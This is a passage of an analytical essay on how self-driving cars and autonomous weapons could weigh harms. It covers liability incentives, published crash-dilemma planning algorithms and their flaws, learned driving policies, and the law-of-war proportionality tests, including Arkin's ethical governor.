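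Casey offers Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that keeps closely to the speed limit, as evidence that companies already minimise their liability. Every extra mile per hour shifts risk between the people in the car and the people outside it, yet nobody expects Tesla to work out the morally right speed for each road. But the news story that Casey cites is about a software update that restricted Autopilot to the limit on undivided roads. The limit was already the law before the update, so the law alone had not been enough to keep Autopilot within it. Casey might answer that the human driver gets the speeding ticket, so Tesla had little liability to minimise. That would rescue the theory, but it would also mean that a legal rule steers a company only if the company itself is liable for breaking it.

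### Why the arithmetic may fail

Traffic law barely covers the last seconds before a crash. A car that followed it to the letter would refuse to cross a double yellow line to avoid a drunk pedestrian, even if the only oncoming vehicle were an empty driverless car. There are so few precedents for a programmed choice between victims that a company has to guess how courts will rule. The American law firm Alston & Bird (2017) expected that whether a car protected the passenger or the pedestrian, the other would sue, arguing that the algorithm was defective because it followed a philosophy that hurt them. If each state made its own rule, cars might have to change criterion at the border, and the firm wondered how to warn passengers that their car was about to enter "utilitarian mode".

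Most states judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, a test that, according to a post on LexBlog, does not favour people inside the car over people outside it. That creates a problem for the formula, because s no longer depends on the pedestrians alone. It also depends on how a jury judges the program's choice, which the program would have to predict. The pedestrians' lawyers can argue that the car had another option with 0.5 expected deaths and chose the one with 0.9 because these deaths would cost the operator less. If that persuades a jury to raise the operator's share from 20% to 60%, option A costs $1.08 million, and choosing the wall would have cost less.

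Juries have reacted badly to this sort of calculation before. In 1973 a General Motors engineer wrote a memo that valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that deaths in fuel fires cost the company about $2.40 for each of its cars on the road. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury saw the memo in a case about six people burned when their Chevrolet's fuel tank exploded. It awarded $4.9 billion, nearly all of it punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The judge cut the total to about $1.2 billion. An automated car's cost function is also a written record of the values assigned to harms, and it is more exact than the memo.

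Much less than that would change the choice at the crossing. If the three pedestrians' risks are independent, braking kills at least one of them about 66% of the time. Punitive damages averaging just under $1 million per fatal crash would then make A more expensive than the wall, if juries punished only the choice of A. But a company can hardly estimate these damages reliably. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, writes that there is often no clear basis for predicting a punitive award, even when the compensatory award is known. Marchant (2020) expects jurors to be particularly harsh on automated vehicles, and to make larger and more frequent punitive awards than in past cases against carmakers. Judges may not be much more lenient. Rachlinski, in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested judges on fault and damages, and discusses the results as judicial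 bias against such vehicles.

The opposite worry is that the penalties will be too small to matter. A company can lose no more than it has. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* describes large corporations that declared bankruptcy when claims piled up, leaving injured people with a small fraction of what they were owed. A start-up with $5 million and no insurance would lose the same $5 million whether it owed $2 million each for three deaths or for thirty. Even a rich company may care more about sales than liability, because a car with a reputation for sacrificing its passengers could cost its maker far more in lost revenue than it would save in court.

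Casey anticipates much of this in a long footnote that lists insurers, consumer psychology, media backlash and legal uncertainty, among other things, and replies that such complications will make the robots' behaviour more nuanced but no more ethical. That may well be true, but it undercuts some of the essay's optimism, since voters have much less control over what worries a marketing department than over a damages rule, which they can amend.

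### The Mercedes remark

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* at the Paris motor show that if you know you can save at least one person, you should save that one. He added: "Save the one in the car." According to Fortune (2016), the reasoning was that crashes are so chaotic that the software should prioritise the lives it has most control over. The Fortune article also suggested that the policy would make the cars more attractive to buyers.

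The occupant-first rule would not have made the cars cheaper to defend. At the crossing, the rule and its tie-break send the car into the cyclist, the most expensive of the three options at $1.4 million. Holmes's bad man would not choose von Hugo's rule, though it makes sense for a company that wants to sell cars, or for one that takes its control over a crash to be as limited as von Hugo described.

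Within days there was an uproar, and the parent company, Daimler, issued a statement, which Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints in full. Daimler said that *Car and Driver* had misquoted its official, that the company had made no decision in favour of occupants, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. It added that deciding in favour of one person and against another was illegal in Germany and in other countries with similar laws. It also said that its engineers were working to avoid dilemmas altogether, and that it would follow the law and whatever society found acceptable.

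Casey opens *Amoral Machines* with this episode, and Daimler's appeal to German law fits the theory well enough. The speed of the retreat suggests that bad publicity mattered at least as much. Kirchmair thinks the law must stop announcements like von Hugo's, because a company has no right to decide in advance who lives and who dies. Daimler's statement doesn't fully answer that objection, because it specifies what the company will not weigh but leaves open what a Mercedes will do when braking is not enough.

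### Who pays in late 2026

Most claims will reach an insurer before they reach a carmaker. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that standard policies do not usually cover the risks of self-driving cars and that insurers are adapting. Herger's *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets* (2026) reports that European insurers are adapting too. Pricing by the mile weakens the incentive Casey describes. A robotaxi company with full cover pays the same premium whether its car hits three pedestrians or a wall, until the insurer next sets the rate. The insurer has a stronger reason than the company to care how the car chooses between harms, but it doesn't write the software.

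In the United States, liability is mainly a matter of state law. Victims can sue the company running the car for negligence, or the manufacturer for a defective product, and many cases end in a settlement that sets no precedent. General Motors settled with a motorcyclist who said that one of its self-driving cars had knocked him down, so no court decided whether the company was at fault. The clearest recent example of the formula at work involves driver assistance, where a human is still supposed to watch the road. In August 2025 a Miami jury considered a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. It put the victims' losses at $129 million and Tesla's share of the blame at 33%, which comes to about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the total, which a program would have missed even if it had estimated D and s perfectly.

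Great Britain has a simpler system on paper. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car that the government recognises as automated causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims, including an injured occupant, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims don't have to prove that the software was faulty. The insurer pays less if a victim was partly to blame, but English judges have rarely found a pedestrian more to blame than a driver unless the pedestrian suddenly moved into the car's path. If they treat automated cars the same way and leave 60% of the cost with the insurer, it would pay $1.08 million for the pedestrians at the crossing, and hitting the wall would be the cheapest option.

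In Germany the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, pays first, through compulsory insurance. The keeper is liable even without fault, up to a total of €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident if the car was driving itself. An adult victim's contributory fault reduces the payment, but children under ten bear no blame for accidents with motor vehicles unless they acted intentionally. If the three pedestrians were eight years old, s would rise from 20% to 100%, and with equal awards a liability-minimising car would turn away from them into the wall. If the occupant is also the keeper, however, they cannot claim against their own liability cover and have to pursue the manufacturer. A program that counted only the keeper's liability would therefore assign zero liability to hitting the wall and steer the keeper into it.

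Manufacturers will soon face greater liability under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to put it into national law. The directive treats software as a product in its own right and makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise from updates under their control. It also stops member states from capping a manufacturer's total liability, as Germany had done at €85 million for identical defects. A victim still has to show that the car was defective, but if technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect once the victim has shown that it is likely. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the cost function after a crash like the one at the crossing.

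## How do engineers write such trade-offs into driving software?

A car's cost function consists mostly of terms for ordinary driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane, braking gently and arriving on time. Engineers who want a car to handle dilemmas usually add to this function instead of writing a separate routine for emergencies. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a planner that takes this approach. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp developed it at the Technical University of Munich, and anyone can download the code.

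### A sum of risks

The Munich planner repeats the usual cycle of generating candidate paths, or trajectories, scoring them and driving the one with the best score. Before scoring, it also estimates the risk each trajectory poses to every nearby road user, including the car itself, and groups the trajectories by whether they are acceptable, so that it scores only the best group.

Risk here means p × H, the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. To estimate p, the software uses a neural network to predict each other road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of alternatives around it. The planner then calculates how likely the car is to collide with that person or vehicle at each moment. This calculation accounts only for uncertainty about what other road users will do and ignores the chance that the sensors have missed somebody.

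Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The square root is the speed at which the two come together, and the fraction is A's share of the jolt. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A second formula turns this into harm:

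H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people outside them. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The formula does not include age, sex or property damage.

H is based on the probability of at least a serious injury on a standard medical scale, so a badly broken thigh counts as much as a death. The Munich group chose this measure because it did not want its software to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. As a result, nobody can program a "fewest deaths" rule using H alone.

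The planner takes the highest value of p × H along a trajectory as that trajectory's risk to the person. If this risk exceeds a cap, called the maximum acceptable risk, the planner may use the trajectory only when it has no better one. The cap can keep a car behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. In a dilemma, every trajectory exceeds the cap, so the cap can't determine which one to choose. The planner then drops comfort and travel time from its cost function and counts only risk.

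### Weighing the principles

The risk part of the cost function combines four principles:

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk to all road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of users, so it penalises inequality. J_M is the maximin term for the greatest possible harm. J_R is a discount on the risk to people responsible for the danger. The w's are weights.

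The scores below apply the first two terms to the crossing, using the earlier chances of death as the planner's risk values. They leave out the maximin term, which is again the same for all three options, and the discount, which comes later.

| Option | Average risk | Average difference | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake into the pedestrians | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| B: swerve into the cyclist | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
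| C: swerve into the wall | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, the car hits the wall. If the weight on equality is more than four times the weight on average risk, the car brakes into the pedestrians, because danger is spread more equally when three people share it than when one person bears it alone.

The equality term can also make the planner choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose option A also put the cyclist and the occupant at a risk of 0.3. The average risk would rise to 0.30, but the average difference would fall to zero, so the total would drop from 0.36 to 0.30. The planner would choose to endanger all five people over endangering only three of them. Derek Parfit called the general problem the levelling-down objection to equality. Weighting equality less than two-thirds as heavily as average risk would avoid it in this case, but the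 Munich group used equal weights in its tests.

The responsibility discount depends on a score r between 0 and 1. A road user gets a higher score for breaking traffic rules, and motor vehicles always get a small one because of the danger they create. If the planner reduced the three pedestrians' share of the average risk by the fraction r, a score above one-third would make it steer toward them instead of the wall (ignoring the car's own small score).

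The printed formula, however, divides the average risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the discount. With five road users, each person's risk counts for a fifth in the average, while a score of 0.5 would subtract half. The pedestrians' risk would then have a negative weight in these two terms, so the formula would favor endangering them. The paper's text plainly rules this out, and the error is probably a slip in the notation. But it would lower the score at which the car steers toward the pedestrians from one-third to one-fifteenth, and a reader who checked only the verbal description would not notice it.

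### What the Munich tests found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not factor in risk. Since nearly all the risk values were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk about the same as the selfish planner did and lowered the risk to everyone else, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

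This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the risk values come from the same formulas that the ethical planner minimises. The simulated crashes are a better test, and in those the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The Munich group attributes this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The simulated road users also followed fixed courses and never reacted to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility term. The results are good evidence that the planner follows its formula, but only weak evidence that it would reduce the number of people hurt.

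*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the planner, modifying its model and improving the network that predicts where road users will go. According to *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo objected that such planners do not make clear how their designers chose the principles or how the software resolves conflicts between them. The second objection seems right even though the formula is public, because the software resolves those conflicts with weights that the Munich group left, like the cap, for society to set.

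### Rules that outrank other rules

Some engineers doubt that every goal should be a weighted term in one cost function. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) begins with a simple controller whose cost function penalises straying from the intended path and jerking the steering wheel. A large penalty for hitting pedestrians could be added, but the car should avoid a pedestrian however sharply it has to steer, and weighting a collision a million times as heavily as a steering movement is a clumsy way to encode that rule. Very unequal weights can also make the mathematics unstable, so that the controls jump about.

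Engineers can instead make the rule a constraint. J. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, then both at Stanford, compare costs to consequentialism, the view that only results matter, and constraints to deontological ethics, which treats some acts as forbidden. Their approach suits model predictive control. The software predicts the car's motion over the next few seconds for many possible sequences of steering commands, finds the lowest-cost sequence that breaks no constraint, carries out its first command and repeats the process.

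In a dilemma, no sequence satisfies every constraint, so the problem is what mathematicians call infeasible. A program that only reported this would leave the car without instructions, so Gerdes and Thornton use slack variables. The rule "stay at least a metre from the cyclist" becomes "stay at least 1 − s metres from the cyclist", and the program adds W × s to the cost, where W is a very large weight. When the car can obey the rule, s is zero and the weight has no effect. When it can't, the car breaks the rule by as little as possible. Engineers can rank the rules by giving some larger weights than others.

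One proposed set of rules for self-driving cars is modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle would break the first rule. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding the object would break one of the first two.

At the crossing, the wall counts as "any other object", so the car drives into it. No rule covers the occupant. The car would hit a concrete pillar as readily as a hedge, because the rules classify what it might hit and do not estimate injuries. Gerdes and Thornton regard this as a strength. Sensors can tell a cyclist from a truck fairly reliably, but nobody knows how to calculate the outcome of a crash from a laser scan. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the rules will sometimes give a worse result than a perfect calculation would, because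 the rules let people understand the car's priorities.

Their simulations concern a milder conflict, in which an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there. If they are soft, it goes round on whichever side has the lower penalty. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) describes a real test vehicle facing a similar obstruction on a road with a double yellow line. These tests show that constraints and slack variables work in a moving car, while the Munich simulations could not show this for a sum of risks. But nobody was in danger during the tests, and the pedestrian rule never had to give way.

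Gerdes has since taken a different position. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview about work with Ford, he says that a car owes every road user a duty of care. If someone breaks the rules and creates an emergency, the car must do all it physically can to avoid hitting that person without involving anyone else in the crash. The pedestrians at the crossing walked out against the light, so on this principle the car should brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane (option A). Under the 2016 hierarchy, it would have steered into the wall. Both designs are clear enough for an engineer to program, and Gerdes would presumably call both reasonable, but the choice between them changes who dies.

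He has also become stricter about traffic law. The 2016 chapter treated obeying it as a goal that the car could weigh against getting through traffic, since human drivers do the same. By 2023 he thought a car should break the law only to avoid a collision.

### Ranking the road users

Slack variables only approximate a strict hierarchy, because however large the weights, a big enough violation of a minor rule can outweigh a tiny violation of a major one. Lexicographic optimisation prevents this by ranking options the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter, then by the second only among words that share the first. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes a planner of this type that ranks road users by priority. It reduces the collision risk to the highest-ranked group first, then works down the ranking.

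If pedestrians rank first at the crossing, the planner eliminates A, which puts them at risk, and is left with B and C. If cyclists rank second, it eliminates B and hits the wall. If the occupant ranks first, the planner rules out the wall, and the car then hits the cyclist if pedestrians rank second, or the pedestrians if cyclists do. A regulator can see these priorities more easily in a ranked list than in the numerical weights of a weighted sum.

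The strictness causes a practical problem because risk estimates are continuous, so two trajectories almost never tie exactly. If one trajectory gives the pedestrians a risk of 0.0010 and another gives them 0.0011, a strict planner takes the first, regardless of the risk to the cyclist. Engineers can treat differences below some threshold as ties, but then they have to choose the threshold.

There is also a mathematical obstacle. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no formula giving each option a single number can reproduce a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities, so a cost function can only approximate one. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses such an approximation to convert a rulebook, a list of driving rules in order of importance, into a single adjustable function that standard methods can minimise. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal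 Temporal Logic* (2026) combines this approach with a formal language for statements about quantities over time, such as "the distance to every pedestrian stays above one metre for the next five seconds". When a car can't satisfy all its rules, a minimum-violation planner breaks the least important ones, and by as little as it can.

### Training a driver on a cost

All these planners use a formula to compare trajectories while the car is moving. A learned policy instead uses a neural network to turn the car's observations directly into actions. In reinforcement learning, the network's actions in a simulator are scored with numerical rewards, and training gradually adjusts the network to increase those rewards.

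Dianzhao Li and Ostap Okhrin of the Technical University of Dresden trained such a network, EthicAR, with the Munich group's formulas for harm and risk. They used safe reinforcement learning, a variant that keeps danger out of the reward. The network maximises its reward for driving well while keeping its expected total cost, which consists of the Munich terms for average risk, inequality and greatest harm, below a limit η. During training, a multiplier raises the penalty when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under.

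They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenarios that Waymo, the robotaxi company, recorded in American cities, and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, 0.6, the average risk to other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version trained only on the car's own risk and 0.398 for a version with no risk cost. The ethical version also had the lowest risk for the car itself, 0.029 compared with 0.041 for the selfish one.

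Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car. That is plausible, since a crash can harm both parties, but with the loosest limit, 1.0, the selfish version was safer for its own car, at 0.025 against 0.031. The results also vary a lot between scenarios, and the 0.071 figure has a standard deviation of 0.074. The benefit over a network with no risk cost is large enough to believe, but the difference between ethical and selfish training is much less certain. As in Munich, the score comes from the same formula as the training. The simulator also gave the network accurate positions for nearby road users, which real sensors do not always do.

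The comparison with simpler networks shows that a car trained on an ethical criterion can do worse by that criterion than one trained to be selfish. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the cost is almost always close to zero and a network has little to learn from. EthicAR trains repeatedly on the moments that it predicted worst, and it remembers the last few observations. In the training runs that Li and Okhrin plot, only the full system kept its cost under the limit. A version without the memory, trained on the same ethical cost with the strictest limit, imposed an average risk of 0.213 on others, compared with 0.158 when the same network was trained selfishly.

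### Training a driver on people's judgements

A network can also learn a criterion that nobody has written down. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that takes over from a car's normal software when braking cannot prevent a crash. It chooses whether to keep going, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers trained it on a set of 200 written scenarios, holding back 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction.

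A codebook defined the right answer under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer was the direction with the fewest pedestrian casualties, and the Kantian answer was always to keep going. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that the Kantian condition tests only whether their training works, because a program could score 100% on it without using its input.

For the utilitarian condition they used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that chatbot developers use to make answers more helpful. People looked at pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each outcome a score R so that

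P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If one outcome scores one point higher than another, people would therefore be expected to prefer it about 73% of the time. The first network then learned to choose high-scoring actions. The learned score made up 70% of its reward, and fixed safety terms made up the other 30%.

The network trained with human feedback matched the utilitarian answer in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When Mbrice and colleagues removed the feedback and trained directly on a reward from the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They infer that people reward self-sacrifice and inaction even when more people die as a result, and that the network learned this preference.

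The data can't support that conclusion. The "people" were two students. The network trained on their choices never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, although left was the correct answer in half of them, so a program that always swerved left would have scored higher. A preference for inaction might explain why a network keeps going too often, but neither that nor a preference for self-sacrifice explains why it would swerve right and never left. A reward model that had overfitted a few noisy comparisons could easily produce that pattern, and one of the paper's captions describes overfitting to noise. The 90.3% is also hard to compare with the 42.5%. It can't be a score on 40 scenarios, since 36 correct answers make 90% and 37 make 92.5%, so it probably comes from the training curve.

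Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are too few and that the pattern may not hold for anyone else. Their results still support a more modest point, that asking people which crash looks better is an unreliable way to make a car follow a particular theory.

### Asking the car to think again

A third kind of recent work supervises the driving software without changing it. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives each of three parties affected by the car's driving a score between 0 and 1. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes too close or follows closely for more than five seconds, and the driver's falls after ten seconds stuck behind the cyclist. If any score drops below 0.7, the car has to plan a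 new route, and the planner may temporarily lower the penalty for entering a forbidden part of the road.

In the one simulated situation, a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. Without supervision, it stays behind the cyclist, stopping and starting, and reaches its goal after 35 seconds. With supervision, the driver's score falls below the threshold at 11.5 seconds, and the car overtakes across the centre line and reaches its goal at 18 seconds. The supervisor detects when someone's reasons have been overridden for too long, but it doesn't decide whose reasons should take priority. One overtaking manoeuvre isn't enough evidence to tell whether it would do this sensibly in heavy traffic.

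*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, by the same group, addresses how to choose between the parties. The software computes a weighted sum of the three scores for each of four ways of dealing with the cyclist. With equal weights, it picks the overtaking path that leaves the cyclist the smallest gap, even though the method is designed to respect everyone's reasons. Small changes in the weights can switch the choice to another path.

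Suryana and colleagues also multiply the sum by a balance factor, which shrinks when the weights favour one party and reaches zero if a party's weight is zero. They intend this to stop designers from ignoring anyone. But the factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same amount and, unless it is zero, can't change which path ranks first.

### Where would a rule go in a neural network?

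A more basic objection is that a trained network has no line of code where an engineer could insert a verdict about trolley cases. Keeling calls this the Impossible Deliberation Argument. Himmelreich put it more cautiously in 2018, when he saw "a risk of a discontinuity of approaches between ethics and engineering" because neural networks were so prominent (quoted in Keeling).

Keeling concedes too much in saying that this rules out algorithms like Leben's. The Munich planner also uses an explicit formula to compare the risks to everyone on the road, and it handles uncertainty by working with probabilities. Software can clearly deliberate in this way, whether or not the planner's weights are good.

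The argument is stronger against end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns camera images into control commands. Tesla replaced most of the hand-written driving code in its Full Self-Driving software with such a network in version 12, which it released widely in 2024. Engineers cannot directly raise the weight that network gives to cyclists.

Even so, engineers can insert moral judgements in training. Li and Okhrin's reward function deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 15 for leaving the road. These numbers rank harms as plainly as any cost function, and some are questionable. Because leaving the road is penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian, a car trained on this reward might have little reason to choose a ditch over a person, although the separate risk cost would push it towards the ditch.

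Engineers can also apply a rule to the network's output. Suryana and colleagues say that their scoring layer could sit on top of an end-to-end planner, and Waymo has described an onboard layer that checks the trajectories its learned model generates. A scoring layer can choose between two harms only if the network generates more than one trajectory, including the one the rule would rank highest. A network that learned from careful drivers may never generate a trajectory that steers into a wall. A layer that only checks for safety has the same problem as Gerdes and Thornton's constraints, because every trajectory fails the check in a dilemma. What the car does then depends on a fallback that someone has to write.

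Keeling's own reply is that a criterion of rightness can guide the design without being the car's decision procedure. This relies on value-sensitive design, in which engineers, philosophers and the people affected work through the ethical consequences of technical choices together. Thornton used a version of it to design a speed controller for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and tested the results on a closed course after two rounds of design. Moral aims shaped how the controller slows the car, but it does not apply a moral theory while driving. It adjusts the speed according to the estimated probability that the pedestrian will step out.

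The reply is sound as far as it goes, and it matters more for learned drivers, though acting on it also takes more work. Someone who knows the Munich formula and its weights can work out by hand what the car would do at the crossing. With a trained network, the only way to find out is to put it in the situation and watch, and the failed versions of EthicAR show that knowing the training cost isn't enough to predict the result. Ordinary traffic recordings contain hardly any dilemmas, so engineers must construct large numbers of them for the tests and decide beforehand which outcomes count as failures. They must also repeat the tests after every retraining, since a network that has learned to merge more smoothly may also have changed what it does when the bus comes across the bridge.

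*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* anticipated part of this in 2014. Goodall found no obvious way to encode human morality in software. He proposed starting with explicit rules, then moving to machine learning, and finally requiring the system to explain its decisions in ordinary language. Some driving models now produce written reasons alongside their trajectories. Engineers can read these reasons far more easily than a few billion weights, but the reasons may not have influenced where the car went.

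## How would a weapon weigh civilian deaths against a target?

A car's cost function counts every collision as a loss, but a weapon's program has to count some destruction as a success and limit the harm to bystanders that this success can justify. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already governs this tradeoff when soldiers make it, and its tests also apply when software selects the moment to fire.

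### Three legal tests

The International Committee of the Red Cross is a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how the tests of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to autonomous weapons.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Wounded or surrendering soldiers may not be attacked, and neither may civilians unless they are directly taking part in the fighting. For a program this is a labelling problem, and the right label can change within seconds. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them stays protected, but one who is stealing them for the enemy can lawfully be shot while the theft lasts. The two may look identical on camera. Tanks, warships and military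 radars are much easier to label, because they are military objectives "by nature" and rarely stop being so.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the harm to civilians who are not its target would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The wording comes from a 1977 treaty that the United States never ratified, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude in a study of customary law that the rule applies in all armed conflicts, including those within a single country.

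Even a proportionate attack is unlawful if the attacker skipped a feasible precaution, such as checking the target again, using a smaller bomb or warning the people nearby. According to an ICRC report on a meeting of experts, incidental harm to civilians can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

The automated gun at the field hospital has to pass all these tests before it shoots at the drone, because the treaty counts defensive violence as an attack. Distinction is easy here, because an armed military drone is a military objective by nature. Firing before the drone reaches the busy street might be a feasible precaution. It is harder to judge whether two or three dead passers-by would be excessive.

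### No agreed exchange rate

Suppose engineers tried to write the proportionality test as a line of code. They would need the expected civilian deaths D, a number V for the military advantage, and an exchange rate k, the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. The weapon may fire only if

D ≤ k·V

If analysts rate an enemy radar at 10 and the strike would probably kill four civilians, the weapon fires when k is 0.5, which sets the limit at five deaths, but not when k is 0.3, which sets it at three. The Munich planner's weights had to balance average risk against inequality of risk, which both concern risk, whereas k has to weigh civilian deaths against progress in a war.

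No treaty or court has set a value for k. In April 2007, at a US Army course on the law of war, an American officer preparing to deploy to Iraq asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. The panelists were an Israeli military planner, an ICRC legal adviser and a prominent American commentator, and their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely "unreasonable". A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal had already thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm. It suggested judging by what a reasonable military commander would do. A court can apply that standard, but it doesn't give a programmer a value for k.

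V is hardly easier to determine. Destroying a tank may matter a great deal just before an offensive and very little just before a ceasefire, even if the weapon's sensor data is the same. The value of one strike can also depend on others. The ICRC gives the example of loitering munitions, drones that circle until they detect a target, attacking radars as part of a larger raid on an air-defence system. Destroying each radar is worth more as part of the raid than it would be alone. V can't be calculated from the weapon's own sensor data, so people at headquarters would have to supply it and keep it up to date.

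For the hospital gun, it is unclear what should count toward V. The obvious argument for firing is that twenty patients will otherwise die, but the legal test weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and lawyers disagree about whether saving civilians or patients counts as a military advantage. A program following the fewest-deaths rule would fire because three deaths are fewer than twenty. That may well be the right choice, but the program would not have applied the legal test.

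Somebody who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. The ICRC concludes that commanders must check in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. This is stricter than a limit on expected deaths. For example, a loitering munition will probably hit an enemy truck on an empty road, but has a one-in-ten chance of hitting it in a market, where twenty civilians would die. The expected number of deaths is two, which might be acceptable for an important truck. On the ICRC's view, however, the market strike must be lawful by itself because it is foreseeable. The commander would need to keep the munition away from the market or not launch it.

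### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to build these tests into a machine, which he described in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). With two colleagues and funding from the US Army, he also built a prototype of the central component, the "ethical governor". It is a layer of software between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. The name comes from the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to regulate their speed.

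The governor first turns data into simple statements. The robot's perception software labels each possible target, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, and gives a number for how certain the label is. If the certainty reaches a threshold chosen before the mission, the governor records that the target "is discriminated", meaning confidently identified. Other statements come from maps and orders, such as that the target is inside the zone where the robot may attack.

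The next constraints forbid attacks. Each is a logical formula with an explanation for human readers. The one protecting cultural property reads, in effect, "the target is discriminated AND the target is close to a cultural landmark". If any such formula is true, the governor blocks the attack. In one simulation, a drone identified enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone. Its control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in the governor's long-term memory, and changing them requires two keys. Prohibitions from a particular mission's orders are easier to replace.

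The robot may attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If no obligation applies, it holds its fire and carries on with its mission. This default of restraint is probably the design's most attractive feature in a dispute about what a machine may do by itself.

If an obligation applies, the governor then checks proportionality. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries each possible release point. It discards any that would break a prohibition, and for each of the rest it adds up the damage to buildings and the likely casualties, a total that Arkin's code labels "carnage". It keeps the release point with the lowest total and looks up whether that much harm is acceptable. If it isn't, the governor tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not attack.

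The governor uses a lookup table to determine how much collateral damage a target justifies. Someone rates the target's military necessity from 1 to 5. The table permits no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Arkin and colleagues described these values as purely hypothetical, but the last row is troubling even as an illustration. "High" is the top category, so the table would permit any amount of civilian harm for a level 5 target, whereas the law limits civilian harm however important the target is.

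### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

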